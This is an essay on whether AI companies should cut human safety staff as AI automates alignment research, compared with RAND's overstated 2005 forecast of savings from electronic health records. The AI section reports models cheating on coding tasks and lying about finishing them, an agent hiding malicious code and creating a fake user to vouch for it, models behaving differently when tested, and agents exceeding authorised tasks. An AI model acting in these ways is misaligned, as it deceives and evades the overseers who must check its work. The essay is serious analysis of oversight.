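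A large AI company also probably doesn't have to choose between human safety staff and AI research. At $150 an hour, the 200 or so safety staff in Kolter's count would cost OpenAI $60 million a year. TNW reported in August that the company's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, so the safety staff would cost about 0.15% of revenue, and still less than 1% if the true cost were five times as high. OpenAI could pay for a great deal of AI research without dismissing anybody. The head of a single team with a fixed budget may face this choice, but only if the team keeps the savings. The Superalignment team's history gives some reason to doubt that it would, since half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the 20% of compute it had been promised. If a company is short of chips rather than money, spending less on salaries will not get its safety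 team more chips.

### From more AI research to fewer people

The case for automating alignment research rests on the view that there is far too little of it and that much more will soon be necessary. Automation would be a reason to cut human safety staff if a company instead wanted a fixed amount of research, because every task AI took over would then leave people with less to do.

Leike's figures illustrate the choice between keeping safety staff and cutting them. Suppose 100 researchers spend 99% of their time on tasks that AI can take over and do almost instantly. If all 100 stay and work only on the remaining 1%, the team can produce up to 100 times as much as before. If the company keeps 10 of them, it can produce up to 10 times as much, so a company satisfied with a tenfold increase could let 90 people go. But it would need to know how fast capabilities research will move to know that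 tenfold is enough, and the fear that it will move very fast was the reason for automating alignment research in the first place. Each remaining researcher's time becomes more valuable as AI does more of the work, as long as the company can use the extra results.

Automation does reduce the need for staff on some tasks. Running the same tests before every release and setting up routine experiments are limited amounts of work, and if AI does them reliably, the people who used to do them are free. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that an AI system cannot game. A company could then have too many people who run experiments and too few who can design such evaluations, though some of the first group could learn the second job. Whether the total number of staff should rise or fall depends on how much of each kind of work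 is left, which can't be determined from the hourly price of AI research.

A company would also need to know when its AI systems can work without the people it plans to cut. Transformer asked alignment researchers whether they had a benchmark, behavioural test or even a checklist for deciding whether an AI system was ready to take on alignment research, and they said no.

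## The case for keeping human staff until gains are measured

A company that cuts safety staff without a test of whether AI systems are ready for alignment research is relying on a forecast. Moderate critics of such cuts accept automation but want staff cuts to wait for measured results. Others hold that nobody should trust AI systems with alignment research, because people cannot tell good work from work that only looks good. If AI agents matched a safety team on every available test for a year, moderate critics would let the team shrink, but the others would object that the tests had only measured how good the work looked.

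### The cost of waiting

The moderate view depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Keeping 100 safety staff for a year longer than necessary wastes about $30 million, at $150 an hour, while dismissing them a year too early may lead a company to release a model with a fault they would have found. If such a release would cost the company $10 billion, an invented figure, keeping the staff is worth the money as long as they lower the chance of it by more than 0.3 percentage points. Someone who expects AI to catch the same faults will say that the staff do not lower the chance at all, but the company can test that belief during the year by comparing the AI with the staff.

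Layoffs also take longer to reverse than to carry out. New hires have to learn how the company trains and tests its models, and the former staff who knew this may be working for a competitor.

The weakness of the moderate view is that a company could wait forever, since each new model is a reason to measure again. To avoid this, the company would have to decide in advance which result would justify a smaller team. Meta set a similar condition for content moderation when it promised to deploy AI systems only once they consistently beat its current methods.

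### Research that looks right

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that models are "better at saying things that sound right than things that are right". Ryan Greenblatt blamed training, which can penalise a model for pointing out problems in its own work. Users of Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, found that it missed glaring problems but identified them immediately when asked. This is partly reassuring because a simple question was enough, but somebody had to suspect a problem and ask.

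Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute developed this worry into a detailed argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Their argument applies even if the AI agents are not scheming.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a company that uses each generation of AI agents to help study the next. The research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues fear that the estimate could be wrong even when the company is confident in it.

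Some research tasks are "crisp", meaning that experts can agree on whether the answer is correct, as with a mathematical proof. Others are "fuzzy" and have no clear criteria. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Alignment has many of these because researchers cannot give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the powerful system.

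Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI system's mistakes to be harder to find than those of human researchers. Training on human feedback removes only the errors that people notice. AI agents will also make some errors that no human colleague would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents can also produce far more research than people can read carefully, and some of it may eventually rest on arguments that people cannot follow.

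The last difficulty is that the errors may be correlated. Suppose a company thinks a new model is equally likely to be scheming or not, and each of ten papers, taken alone, would double the odds that it is not. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1 against scheming, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one, which would leave the odds at 2 to 1 and the chance of scheming at 33%. Papers by different people also share assumptions, but copies of one AI model share their training too.

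In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. In alignment, the company may discover its mistake only after it has deployed the model.

The evidence that current models make hidden errors is weaker than the argument. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both, impossible tasks are an extreme case, and the paper describes many such errors as fairly easy to catch at present. Supporters of automation accept the limit Bowkis and colleagues describe. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested automated researchers on ten alignment failures and cites their paper when conceding that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

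The argument gives only limited support for keeping more people. Human reviewers share biases too, and a team of 40 may overlook the same flaw as a team of 20. More reviewers would help if the first 20 were missing errors because they had too much to read. Bowkis and colleagues do not rule out automation. They propose ways to train and check agents on these tasks, including debates between AI systems that narrow a dispute to a point a person can judge. But they think existing methods of this kind cannot yet combine correlated evidence properly.

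Carlsmith argues that AI systems capable enough to help much with safety could also disempower humanity, so a company must align them fairly well before it can safely use them for alignment work.

### Training for high scores

Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), the two warned that this training rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

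Christiano's example came from a test by the AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's maintainers obstructed it, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user and vouched for the first agent's request. An automated researcher that a company rewards for impressing reviewers might also learn to impress them by whatever means work.

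Christiano also said that models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour, as Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. This is a problem for moderate critics, because a year of good test results is a weaker reason to cut staff if the agents behave differently when they think nobody is checking. Some of the measuring would therefore have to be done on the agents' ordinary work.

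Christiano believes there is little time to resolve this. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people would be unable to stop them. He proposes slowing development and does not argue for any particular number of safety staff. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view that no current approach has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI systems to find a solution. He therefore shares the supporters' hope but doubts that the companies can supervise the attempt. He told Patel that their risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong.

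### Redundancy at OpenAI

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned after three and a half years. In an October 2026 essay in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", finding problems after release and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as AI systems become more capable. One of his examples was OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face.

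Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants and busy airports, which have backup systems to keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but thought they took too little care because the company rushed from one launch to the next.

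OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Outside testers provide a second check, so the reply partly answers Robinson, but it does not address his complaint about the pace of launches.

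A second reviewer can catch faults the first one misses, even if the two agree so often that a manager looking for hours to save would cut the second one first. If each reviewer misses one fault in ten, and their misses are independent, only one fault in a hundred gets past both. Two copies of the same AI model may miss exactly the same faults, so one in ten could still get through. Robinson's argument therefore favours checks that fail in different ways. People are one source of such checks, and a differently built AI system might be another.

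### The standing to stop a release

Safety staff also provide independent judgement and have the standing to object. An employee can tell a chief executive that a model is not ready, take the matter to the board, or resign and explain why in public, as Robinson did in an essay for *The Atlantic*. A company risks much less embarrassment by ignoring an automated warning, because the software will not make the warning public.

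In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

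OpenAI gave up a flagship launch because of such evidence, so its safety staff evidently still had influence, even in the season when it dismissed three safety researchers. The case is less useful for deciding how many safety staff OpenAI needs, because automated tests may have produced most of the evidence, and only a few people would have had to read the results and make the decision.

Supporters of a smaller staff can reasonably reply that, with good AI tools, the few people who decide on a release could search every test transcript instead of a sample, and could request another experiment and get the results the same day. They can also argue that a small group would know exactly who was responsible, whereas in a department of 200 everyone may assume that somebody else has checked.

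The reply works best for faults that show up in planned tests, but the number of people matters more for faults that nobody thought to test for. Suppose each of 200 employees has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting such a fault. If their chances are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them does. With 20 employees the chance is 18%, and AI tools would have to make each of them almost ten times as likely to notice and report the fault to bring it back to 87%. Colleagues who share an office and assumptions don't notice faults independently, so the larger team's real advantage is probably smaller.

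A company could test whether a small team with good tools is enough. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a set of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. They also suggest organising teams of people and agents in different ways and seeing which teams reproduce the correct results of finished research. If a company ran such trials with 20 reviewers and then with 10, it would have some evidence about headcount before it dismissed anybody.

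### Where the two sides disagree

Supporters and opponents of early cuts disagree on five points:

1. Whether the projected gains arrive. Supporters extrapolate from tasks on which AI systems already do well. Opponents reply that those tasks are the easiest to score, and that progress on them may reveal little about the rest.

2. Whether the old work disappears or moves to other people. If agents run the experiments and senior researchers spend their evenings reading the output, the company has saved salaries but perhaps not work.

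3. Whether a shortfall is only a delay. Supporters can accept a bad year or two if the next models deliver the gain. Opponents fear that a company will release a dangerous model in the meantime, or that the gain will never come without the people who could have made the systems work.

4. Whether a company can replace the staff it loses. If it can rehire them or find equally good people within months, an early cut is a cheap experiment. Opponents doubt this because few people have the skills, and some of those who leave no longer trust the company.

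5. Whether fewer people can check what AI systems produce. Supporters expect AI to do much of the checking as well. Opponents answer that the checker may have the same blind spots as the researcher, and that people will have more to read just as there are fewer of them to read it.

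## How the savings from electronic health records were projected

In 2005 researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, projected how much electronic health records would save. They collected evidence from hospitals and medical practices where the software had worked, and scaled it up to the whole United States. Supporters of early staff cuts extrapolate from AI's early successes in much the same way.

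Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues added two estimates in *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?*, and the result became known as a saving of about $81 billion a year. They estimated that greater efficiency would save $77.4 billion a year once 90% of hospitals and doctors' offices had the software, which they assumed would take 15 years. Preventing harmful drug reactions would save about $4.5 billion more.

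About three quarters of the efficiency savings were to come from shorter hospital stays and lower spending on drugs, laboratory tests and radiology. The other quarter, $19.3 billion, depended on needing less work from staff. One of its four parts was chart pulls, the work of fetching a patient's paper folder from storage.

| Item | Saving in year 15 | Reduction | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
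| Nursing time | $13.7 billion | 11.4% of demand for nurses | One intensive care unit, a second-hand report from Norway, vendors' estimates |
| Medical records | $2.4 billion | 50% of spending | Conversations with hospital executives |
| Transcription | $1.7 billion | 73.5% of spending | 11 findings, five of them from vendors' websites or prepared for a vendor |
| Chart pulls | $1.5 billion | 63%, the average of 12 findings | Clinics, doctors' own reports, a vendor's website |

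### From single hospitals to the whole country

The RAND team searched more than 1,400 articles and came away with 42 usable findings, according to Girosi, Meili and Scoville (2005), in *Extrapolating Evidence of Health Information Technology Savings and Costs*. Most were before-and-after comparisons at a single hospital or practice. The formula that turned them into national savings appears in a summary of the methods by Bigelow, Fonkych and Girosi (2005), *Technical Executive Summary*:

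**Savings in year t = s × B × N × (pₜ − p₂₀₀₄)**

B is what one provider spends each year on an item such as transcription, and s is the share of that spending the software saves. N is the number of providers in the country. The bracketed term is the increase since 2004 in the share of providers with the software. If 100,000 doctors each spent $7,000 a year on transcription, the software saved half of that, and adoption rose by 40 percentage points, the country would save $140 million a year.

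The RAND formula can count only work that somebody already pays for as a separate item, such as transcription, so it leaves out the time a doctor spends typing. In the equation F = T − C − W, it puts a price on T, the old work that the software takes over. The team separately estimated the costs of software, training, maintenance and a temporary loss of productivity, but did not include work that the software would permanently add to a clinician's day.

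The value of s also depends on which hospitals supplied the evidence. RAND's researchers knew of reports that the software had saved nothing or done harm, and attributed these results to poor implementation. Bigelow and colleagues wrote that they took their data from "the literature on successes" and that it would be too pessimistic to assume that "failures are forever".

It is reasonable to assume that early failures with a new technology are temporary, but that assumption can have a large effect on a forecast. Suppose ten hospitals install the software, and five save 20% while the others save nothing. The average saving is 10%, but someone who counts only the successes will project 20%. The higher figure is right only if the other five eventually catch up. If they failed because their patients or way of working differed, better training may not help.

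The team did allow for some uncertainty by running a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with values drawn at random from a plausible range. Where evidence was thin, the range generally ran from about 50% below the average finding to 50% above it. For a saving of 11.4% of nurses' time, the range would be 5.7% to 17.1%, so the simulation would never produce a hospital where nurses save no time.

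### Nurses, records and charts

Nursing makes up about 70% of the projected staff savings, and the evidence for it came from three sources. At a Veterans Affairs hospital in Long Beach, California, researchers compared nurses' work before and after a ten-bed intensive care unit installed a system, and found a saving of about 11%. An article on Norwegian hospitals cited a 10% saving from a research council report that the RAND team could not obtain. Vendors estimated 12 to 20%.

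Girosi and colleagues gave the intensive care study a weight of 1, the Norwegian figure 0.5 and the vendors' estimates 0.25. With 16% as the middle of the vendors' range, the weighted mean is (11 + 5 + 4) ÷ 1.75, or 11.4%.

The weights hardly matter, since the intensive care unit alone would have given almost the same answer. But the projection used ten beds in one hospital to represent the whole country. Intensive care nurses may well save more time than nurses on an ordinary ward, because they copy down monitor readings all day, which software can collect automatically.

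RAND then treated a saving of 11.4% in nurses' time as a fall of 11.4% in the number of nurses hospitals would need. On a 12-hour shift, each nurse would gain about 82 minutes. A ward with five nurses on duty would gain just under seven hours, which would make the shift much better but would not let the ward manage with four. It would need nine nurses on duty to save one whole shift. Large hospitals can get around this by sharing nurses between wards, and Bigelow and colleagues expected some fixed costs to disappear in the long run. Until then, a hospital that cut its nursing staff by 11.4% would leave some wards short.

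The savings on medical records and chart pulls are easier to believe. A hospital with no paper folders does not need anybody to file or fetch them, and the work does not shift to doctors. The size of the savings is less certain. For medical records, RAND used the opinion of hospital executives that spending would fall by half. For chart pulls, six of the 12 findings came from a vendor's website or from doctors describing their own practices, and these average 84%, compared with 43% for the other six.

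### Transcription and the doctor's time

Girosi and colleagues put spending on transcription at $7,094 a year for each physician. The software would save 73.5% of this, or about $5,214.

The 73.5% is the simple average of 11 findings, which range from 19.6% to 100%. The five from vendors' websites, or from an analysis prepared for a vendor, average 96%. The other six average 55%, and using only those would reduce the saving to about $3,900. Only one of the 11 appeared in a peer-reviewed scientific publication. It came from Partners HealthCare, a large hospital network in Boston, and was a saving of 28.8%, or about $2,040 using RAND's spending figure.

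A practice that stops paying a transcriptionist still needs notes, and unless it buys something else to produce them, the physician types them. If a physician's time is worth $100 an hour, the $5,214 saving equals about 52 hours a year, or 13 minutes a day over 240 working days. The saving is gone if the software adds that much time to the physician's day, which is 39 seconds per patient for a physician who sees 20 patients a day. At $150 an hour, less than nine added minutes a day would cancel the saving. With the Partners figure and $100 an hour, about five would.

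These are net figures, so the time a physician saves by finding test results faster in the EHR could offset extra time spent typing. But *Nothing About Me Without Me*, a review of research on patients' access to their records, cites an earlier review by Poissant and colleagues in which electronic records increased physicians' documentation time by 17%. That would add 13 minutes a day for a physician who used to spend 77 minutes a day on notes.

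RAND counted only a temporary loss of productivity, 15% for three months, which comes to about 72 hours for each physician working eight-hour days. An extra 13 minutes a day comes to about 780 hours over the projection's 15 years.

The example also shows a limitation of counting net hours freed. If a transcriptionist costs $20 an hour, $5,214 pays for about 261 hours of typing. Replacing those with 52 hours of a physician's time frees F = 261 − 52 = 209 hours but saves the practice no money. The practice may even be worse off, because it can hire another transcriptionist much more easily than another physician. The count would need to weight each hour by how hard it is to replace the person who works it.

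Transcription was only about 2% of the projected efficiency savings, so RAND could have been completely wrong about it without much effect on the total. The missing physician time is a bigger problem because it extends beyond transcription. If 500,000 physicians each lost half an hour a day, at $100 an hour, the cost would be $6 billion a year, more than the combined savings on transcription, chart pulls and medical records.

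### RAND's caveats and its critics

The RAND researchers were open about most of this. They called the savings "potential" throughout, meaning what could be saved if nearly everyone adopted connected systems and used them well. Bigelow and colleagues described their results on preventing illness and drug reactions as "estimates of what could be, and not predictions of what will be".

Hillestad (2008), in *The Potential Benefits and Costs of Increased Adoption of Health Information Technology*, told the Senate Finance Committee that the team had also not estimated savings on billing and claims, which he expected to be substantial. He said the estimates were neither best-case nor worst-case. Some studies had found that ordering drugs by computer led to more errors, but the team assumed that vendors would fix those systems or that other hospitals would not buy them.

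RAND also had a large margin for error. Girosi and colleagues found that savings would be five times costs, so the investment would still pay for itself if a large part of the savings never appeared. This is probably the best defence of the policy RAND recommended, since a government deciding whether to encourage EHRs does not need to know whether they will save $77 billion or $40 billion. The margin is much less help to a hospital deciding how many nurses to employ. It also does not protect against costs that nobody counted.

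The most important caveat for staffing is that saving staff time lowers a hospital's costs only if it cuts staff or avoids hiring. Hillestad and colleagues wrote that the savings would require changes in how providers worked and, in some cases, "resource reduction". They added that providers might use the efficiencies to improve care instead of cutting costs. If nurses spend their 82 minutes with patients, the patients may be better off, but the hospital pays the same wages. Part of the $77.4 billion was therefore a projection of cuts that hospitals had yet to make.

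David Himmelstein and Steffie Woolhandler of Harvard Medical School argued in the same issue of *Health Affairs* as the projection that RAND had little or no reliable data. They wrote that computer vendors had promised such savings for 30 years while thousands of hospital systems "haven't saved a nickel", according to PNHP's *Projected Savings from Electronic Medical Records Called Illusory* (2005). They also objected that RAND assumed different systems could easily exchange records nationwide, which nobody had yet achieved. Himmelstein, who had run clinical computing at a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned against a national programme to do in every hospital something no hospital had yet done.

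The critics pointed out that medical computing firms had paid for the research. The sponsors were Cerner (which sold EHR software), General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, Johnson and Johnson, and Xerox. An independent steering committee guided the project, and RAND had the full technical report peer-reviewed. The funding is therefore a weaker objection than the use of vendors' figures as evidence, which anyone can find in RAND's tables and remove. Himmelstein and Woolhandler also had a cause, since their group, Physicians for a National Health Program (PNHP), campaigns for national health insurance. Woolhandler argued that only such insurance could cut enough bureaucracy to pay for universal coverage.

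Critics also objected that even real savings would not offset the rising costs of new technology and an ageing population, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Savings from a national electronic heath record*. They may be right, but $77 billion a year would still be worth saving.

In May 2008 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on costs, criticized RAND's estimate of the savings on three grounds. *Obama's Inflated Health 'Savings'* (Henig and Robertson, 2008), an article on the fact-checking site FactCheck.org, lists them. RAND had measured the software's potential effect rather than its likely effect, and had set aside evidence of harm or no effect. It had also compared the future with adoption at its 2004 level, although some providers would have bought the software without a new policy. Henig and Robertson thought none of these points was new, because RAND had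 acknowledged them itself. Rainu Kaushal, a professor of public health at Cornell's medical college, told them that RAND and the CBO were answering different questions, and that she did not expect RAND to be wrong by a factor of ten.

### How politicians used the figure

Government officials were citing large savings estimates before RAND published its own. In 2004 the Secretary of Health and Human Services said that information technology could save $140 billion a year. *Health and Human Services' Estimate of Health Care Cost Savings* (2005), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), traced that figure mainly to two studies, which estimated savings of $78 billion and $44 billion. One of the studies sometimes extrapolated from a single data point to the whole nation. The department also gave GAO an estimate of $30 billion a year in Medicare savings,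 but then said it could not reliably quantify them.

Publications began to alter RAND's estimate on the day it came out. RAND had suggested that better prevention and management of chronic disease could eventually double the $81 billion. The Commonwealth Fund (2005), a health policy foundation, carried a news item that opened with a saving of $162 billion a year. Contemporary Pediatrics reported $81 billion from efficiency plus $4 billion from fewer medical errors, which counted the safety savings twice.

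RAND encouraged politicians to use the work. Two days after publication, Hillestad presented *Can Information Technology Transform Health Care?* (2005), which included a one-slide summary ending with "Government should act now". The slide still described the savings as potential and listed 90% adoption as a condition. A RAND press release (2006) said that wide adoption "could save more than $81 billion annually", but did not mention that it might take 15 years.

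When Barack Obama ran for president, his advisers wrote that RAND had "conservatively estimated" savings of $77 billion a year, and they included the full amount in a plan to save at least $120 billion. Obama promised to lower premiums by up to $2,500 for a typical family by the end of his first term. Hillary Clinton, his rival for the nomination, had also cited RAND.

RAND's schedule did not support that deadline. RAND projected savings of $21.3 billion in the fifth year, 2008, and $59.2 billion in the tenth, 2013, after a first term would have ended. Hillestad told Henig and Robertson that savings would not reach $77 billion until 2019, and that this figure did not subtract the cost of maintaining the software. He was "not real confident" that adoption would reach 90% even by then. A consultant at the Lewin Group pointed out that some of the savings would also have happened under any president.

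The $2,500 promised to families also included money that would go to employers, insurers and the government, and might reach families only indirectly, through higher wages or lower taxes. David Cutler, the Harvard economist who advised the campaign, explained that the figure was total savings divided by the population and multiplied by four. By the same method, RAND's $77 billion comes to about $1,000 for a family of four.

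In his Senate testimony a month later, Hillestad restored most of the conditions. He said adoption might take 10 to 15 years, and that the savings would be spread among insurers, providers and individuals. But he also argued for a subsidy. In RAND's model, paying physicians $1.50 a visit for three years would cost about $2 billion and save about $16 billion over 15 years. The model calculated that return from the projected savings, so the subsidy was worth that much only if those savings were real.

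According to *Electronic Flash in Plan*, a Washington Times opinion piece, Obama kept citing RAND after he became president. RAND's projection was one of several arguments for the subsidies in the 2009 HITECH Act, and it is impossible to say whether Congress would have acted without it. When RAND researchers returned to the subject in 2013, they found that efficiency had improved only marginally, if at all.

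## Where the documentation work went

By 2013, the third year of the federal subsidies, RAND's projected savings had not appeared. The evidence on safety and efficiency was mixed, and the country's annual health care spending had risen by $800 billion since 2005, according to RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise of Health Information* (2013).

The $800 billion increase in spending is weak evidence against RAND's projection. RAND expected efficiency gains to save $77 billion, less than a tenth of that increase, so spending would have risen steeply even if the software had saved the full amount.

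In *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises of Health Information*, RAND's own reassessment, Kellermann and Jones (2013) blamed slow adoption, clinicians' reluctance to spend time mastering software that was hard to use, and health systems' failure to reorganise their work around it. Only about 40% of doctors and 27% of hospitals had at least a basic system, compared with the projected 90%. Systems from different vendors could rarely exchange records. Many vendors had designed their products mainly for documentation and billing, and clinicians were not their main customers.

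Kellermann and Jones defended the 2005 analysis and expected the benefits to follow once its conditions held. Low adoption can fairly explain disappointing national savings. The condition that providers use the software "effectively" is harder to test, because if a hospital saves nothing, someone can always say it used the software badly. Low adoption also can't explain why doctors who already had the software disliked it, so researchers had to measure how clinicians spent their days.

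### How clinicians spend the day

For *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016), Christine Sinsky and colleagues had observers follow 57 physicians in four states for 430 hours. The physicians spent 49.2% of their time on the electronic health record (EHR) and desk work, and 27.0% face to face with patients. They also worked another one to two hours at home each night, according to Wolfe and Welsh's review, *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (2026). The evening figure is less certain because it comes from diaries that only 21 of the physicians kept. "Desk work" includes paperwork, so not all of the 49.2% was spent on the EHR.

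Arndt, Beasley and colleagues (2017), in *Tethered to the EHR*, used the software's own logs to study 142 family physicians in one Wisconsin health system over three years. They estimated that a full-time physician spent 355 minutes a day in the EHR, or nearly six hours, 86 minutes of it outside clinic hours. Clerical tasks took 157 of those minutes:

- writing notes took 84 minutes
- entering orders for drugs, tests and referrals took 43
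- billing codes took 14
- logging in and other administration took 16.

The inbox, where physicians answer messages, renew prescriptions and deal with test results, took another 84 minutes. Physicians spent the remaining 114 minutes mostly reading notes, medication lists and results. Clerical work took 44.2% of their time in the EHR, the figure other authors often quote, and about 23% of their 11.4-hour working day.

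EHR logs don't show whether a physician is typing or talking to a patient with the record open. Arndt and colleagues therefore stopped counting time after 90 seconds without activity, and had an observer follow 14 of the physicians for 63 hours. The observer found them using the EHR for 40% of their time in clinic, slightly less than the roughly 45% recorded in the logs. Fewer than a third of the 142 physicians worked full time or close to it, so the 11.4-hour day is mostly scaled up from shorter work weeks.

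Wolfe and Welsh also summarise two studies with more striking numbers. Tai-Seale and colleagues analysed over 31 million EHR transactions and found that primary care physicians logged 3.08 hours a day on office visits and 3.17 hours on "desktop medicine", the computer work around those visits. Time on desktop medicine grew during the study period, while time with patients fell. These doctors already had the software, so the trend does not show what happened when they switched from paper.

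Hill and colleagues found that emergency physicians spent 43% of their time entering data and 28% with patients, and made nearly 4,000 mouse clicks in a busy ten-hour shift, or about one every nine seconds. The click count is a poor measure of the burden, though, because nobody counted pen strokes on paper charts for comparison, and a quiet shift would have fewer clicks.

*Contribution of Free-Text Comments to the Burden of Documentation* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that nurses make about 640 entries in a 12-hour shift, or nearly one a minute. Many entries are a single number, such as a temperature, which nurses also wrote down on paper. Yin and colleagues examined 209,055 comments that staff at one medical center attached to vital signs in 2018. The EHR hid these comments behind an icon and generally did not copy them into the patient's notes. About a third of their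 content concerned telling a colleague about a result. Staff commented on fewer than one entry in a hundred, so this wasted little time, but it shows how staff can spend time on documentation that hardly anybody will read.

### How much of the work was new

Most of these studies do not compare software with paper. Of the 35 studies of documentation burden that Moy and colleagues reviewed, 27 were done at a single site and only two followed the introduction of a new electronic health record. The review excluded studies that only compared software with paper, so it does not show how rare such comparisons are.

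Most existing comparisons find more work after the switch from paper to electronic records. Poissant and colleagues, for example, found a 17% increase in physicians' documentation time. *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe on pediatric provider documentation* (Pelletier, Watson and colleagues, 2025) concludes from earlier research that documentation takes longer than it did on paper and leaves less time with patients. *Influence of Scribes on Patient-Physician Communication in Primary Care Encounters* (Danak, Guetterman and colleagues, 2019) is more cautious, saying it is unclear whether the increase lasts. It also cites an ophthalmology study in which notes became longer, and took longer to write, over a decade of EHR use.

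Some results favour the software. The review *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* describes clinicians and staff who felt they had less work because records were easier to find and share. In one trial, clinicians reported a lower mental workload on ward rounds with electronic records than with paper.

The Wisconsin figures allow a rough estimate of the new work. If the 17% increase applied there, about 12 of the 84 minutes spent on notes were new. Doctors spent another 20 minutes on messages through the patient portal, a website where patients can write to their doctor. These messages had no paper equivalent. Order entry is harder to divide into old and new work. Doctors used to ask for an X-ray and leave the form to someone else, but now they had to submit the order themselves. If half of the 43 minutes was new, which is a guess, order entry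 adds about 21 minutes.

The total is about 53 minutes a day, far less than six hours but about four times the 13 minutes that would cancel RAND's saving on transcription. The average for all physicians may well be lower, because family physicians probably have more of this work than most specialists and some physicians save time by finding results faster.

The portal messages are a kind of new work (W) that RAND's formula did not account for. Between 2013 and 2016, portal use in the Wisconsin system rose by 62%. Visits did not fall, and phone calls rose by 3%. Most primary care physicians had no time set aside for the messages and answered them on top of a full day of appointments. The messages may be good for patients, who can get an answer without taking time off work.

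Arndt, Micek and colleagues cite a study in which patient messages rose by 57% during the pandemic, and each additional message was associated with 2.32 more minutes in the EHR per day. Wolfe and Welsh report that by 2022–23, the primary care physicians Arndt and colleagues studied were spending 24.4% more time on their inboxes than before the pandemic.

### Nurse staffing

RAND expected hospitals with EHRs to need 11.4% fewer nurses. Furukawa, Raghu and Shao (2010) tested this with data from 326 California hospitals between 1998 and 2007, comparing each hospital with itself as it adopted more of the software. They found no sign that EHRs reduced the demand for nurses or shortened patients' stays, which was another source of RAND's projected savings. At the second stage of adoption, registered nurses worked 15 to 26% more hours per patient day. Adoption was also associated with 6 to 10% higher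 costs per discharge in the medical and surgical units. At the third stage, deaths in hospital from some conditions were 3 to 4% lower, a benefit that would not appear in a staffing budget.

The increase in nurses' hours may have little to do with software. California required hospitals to meet minimum nurse-to-patient ratios from January 2004, midway through the study period. Raja estimates in *How do hospitals respond to input regulation* that the ratios added 58 minutes of nursing time per patient day in the general medical and surgical units of affected hospitals. That is a 16% increase for a ward that had given each patient six hours of nursing a day. A hospital that installed an EHR at about the same time would have ended up with more nurses anyway. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the projected reduction did not show up than that EHRs create work for nurses.

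Staffing rose in the rest of the country too. Between 2004 and 2011, nursing hours per patient day on general hospital wards increased by 11.5%, and registered nurses' hours by 22.9%, according to *Nurse staffing and patient outcomes*. The paper suggests that new staffing laws, concern about quality and a change in Medicare's payment rules may have contributed.

This is consistent with RAND's projection, which was for a reduction relative to what hospitals would otherwise need, and at much higher adoption. But a hospital manager who had cut nursing hours by 11.4% in 2004 and kept them at that level would have had about a fifth fewer hours per patient than the average ward by 2011. A correct forecast of what software saves can still be a poor guide to staffing if demand for the work rises for other reasons.

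### Transcriptionists

Transcriptionists did lose their jobs in large numbers, though later than one might expect.

| Year | All transcriptionists | In hospitals | In physicians' offices | In support-service companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 90,380 | 39,650 | 29,360 | 8,260 |
| 2010 | 95,100 | about 33,300 | about 20,900 | about 14,300 |
| 2025 | 42,000 | about 4,600 | about 16,400 | about 12,600 |

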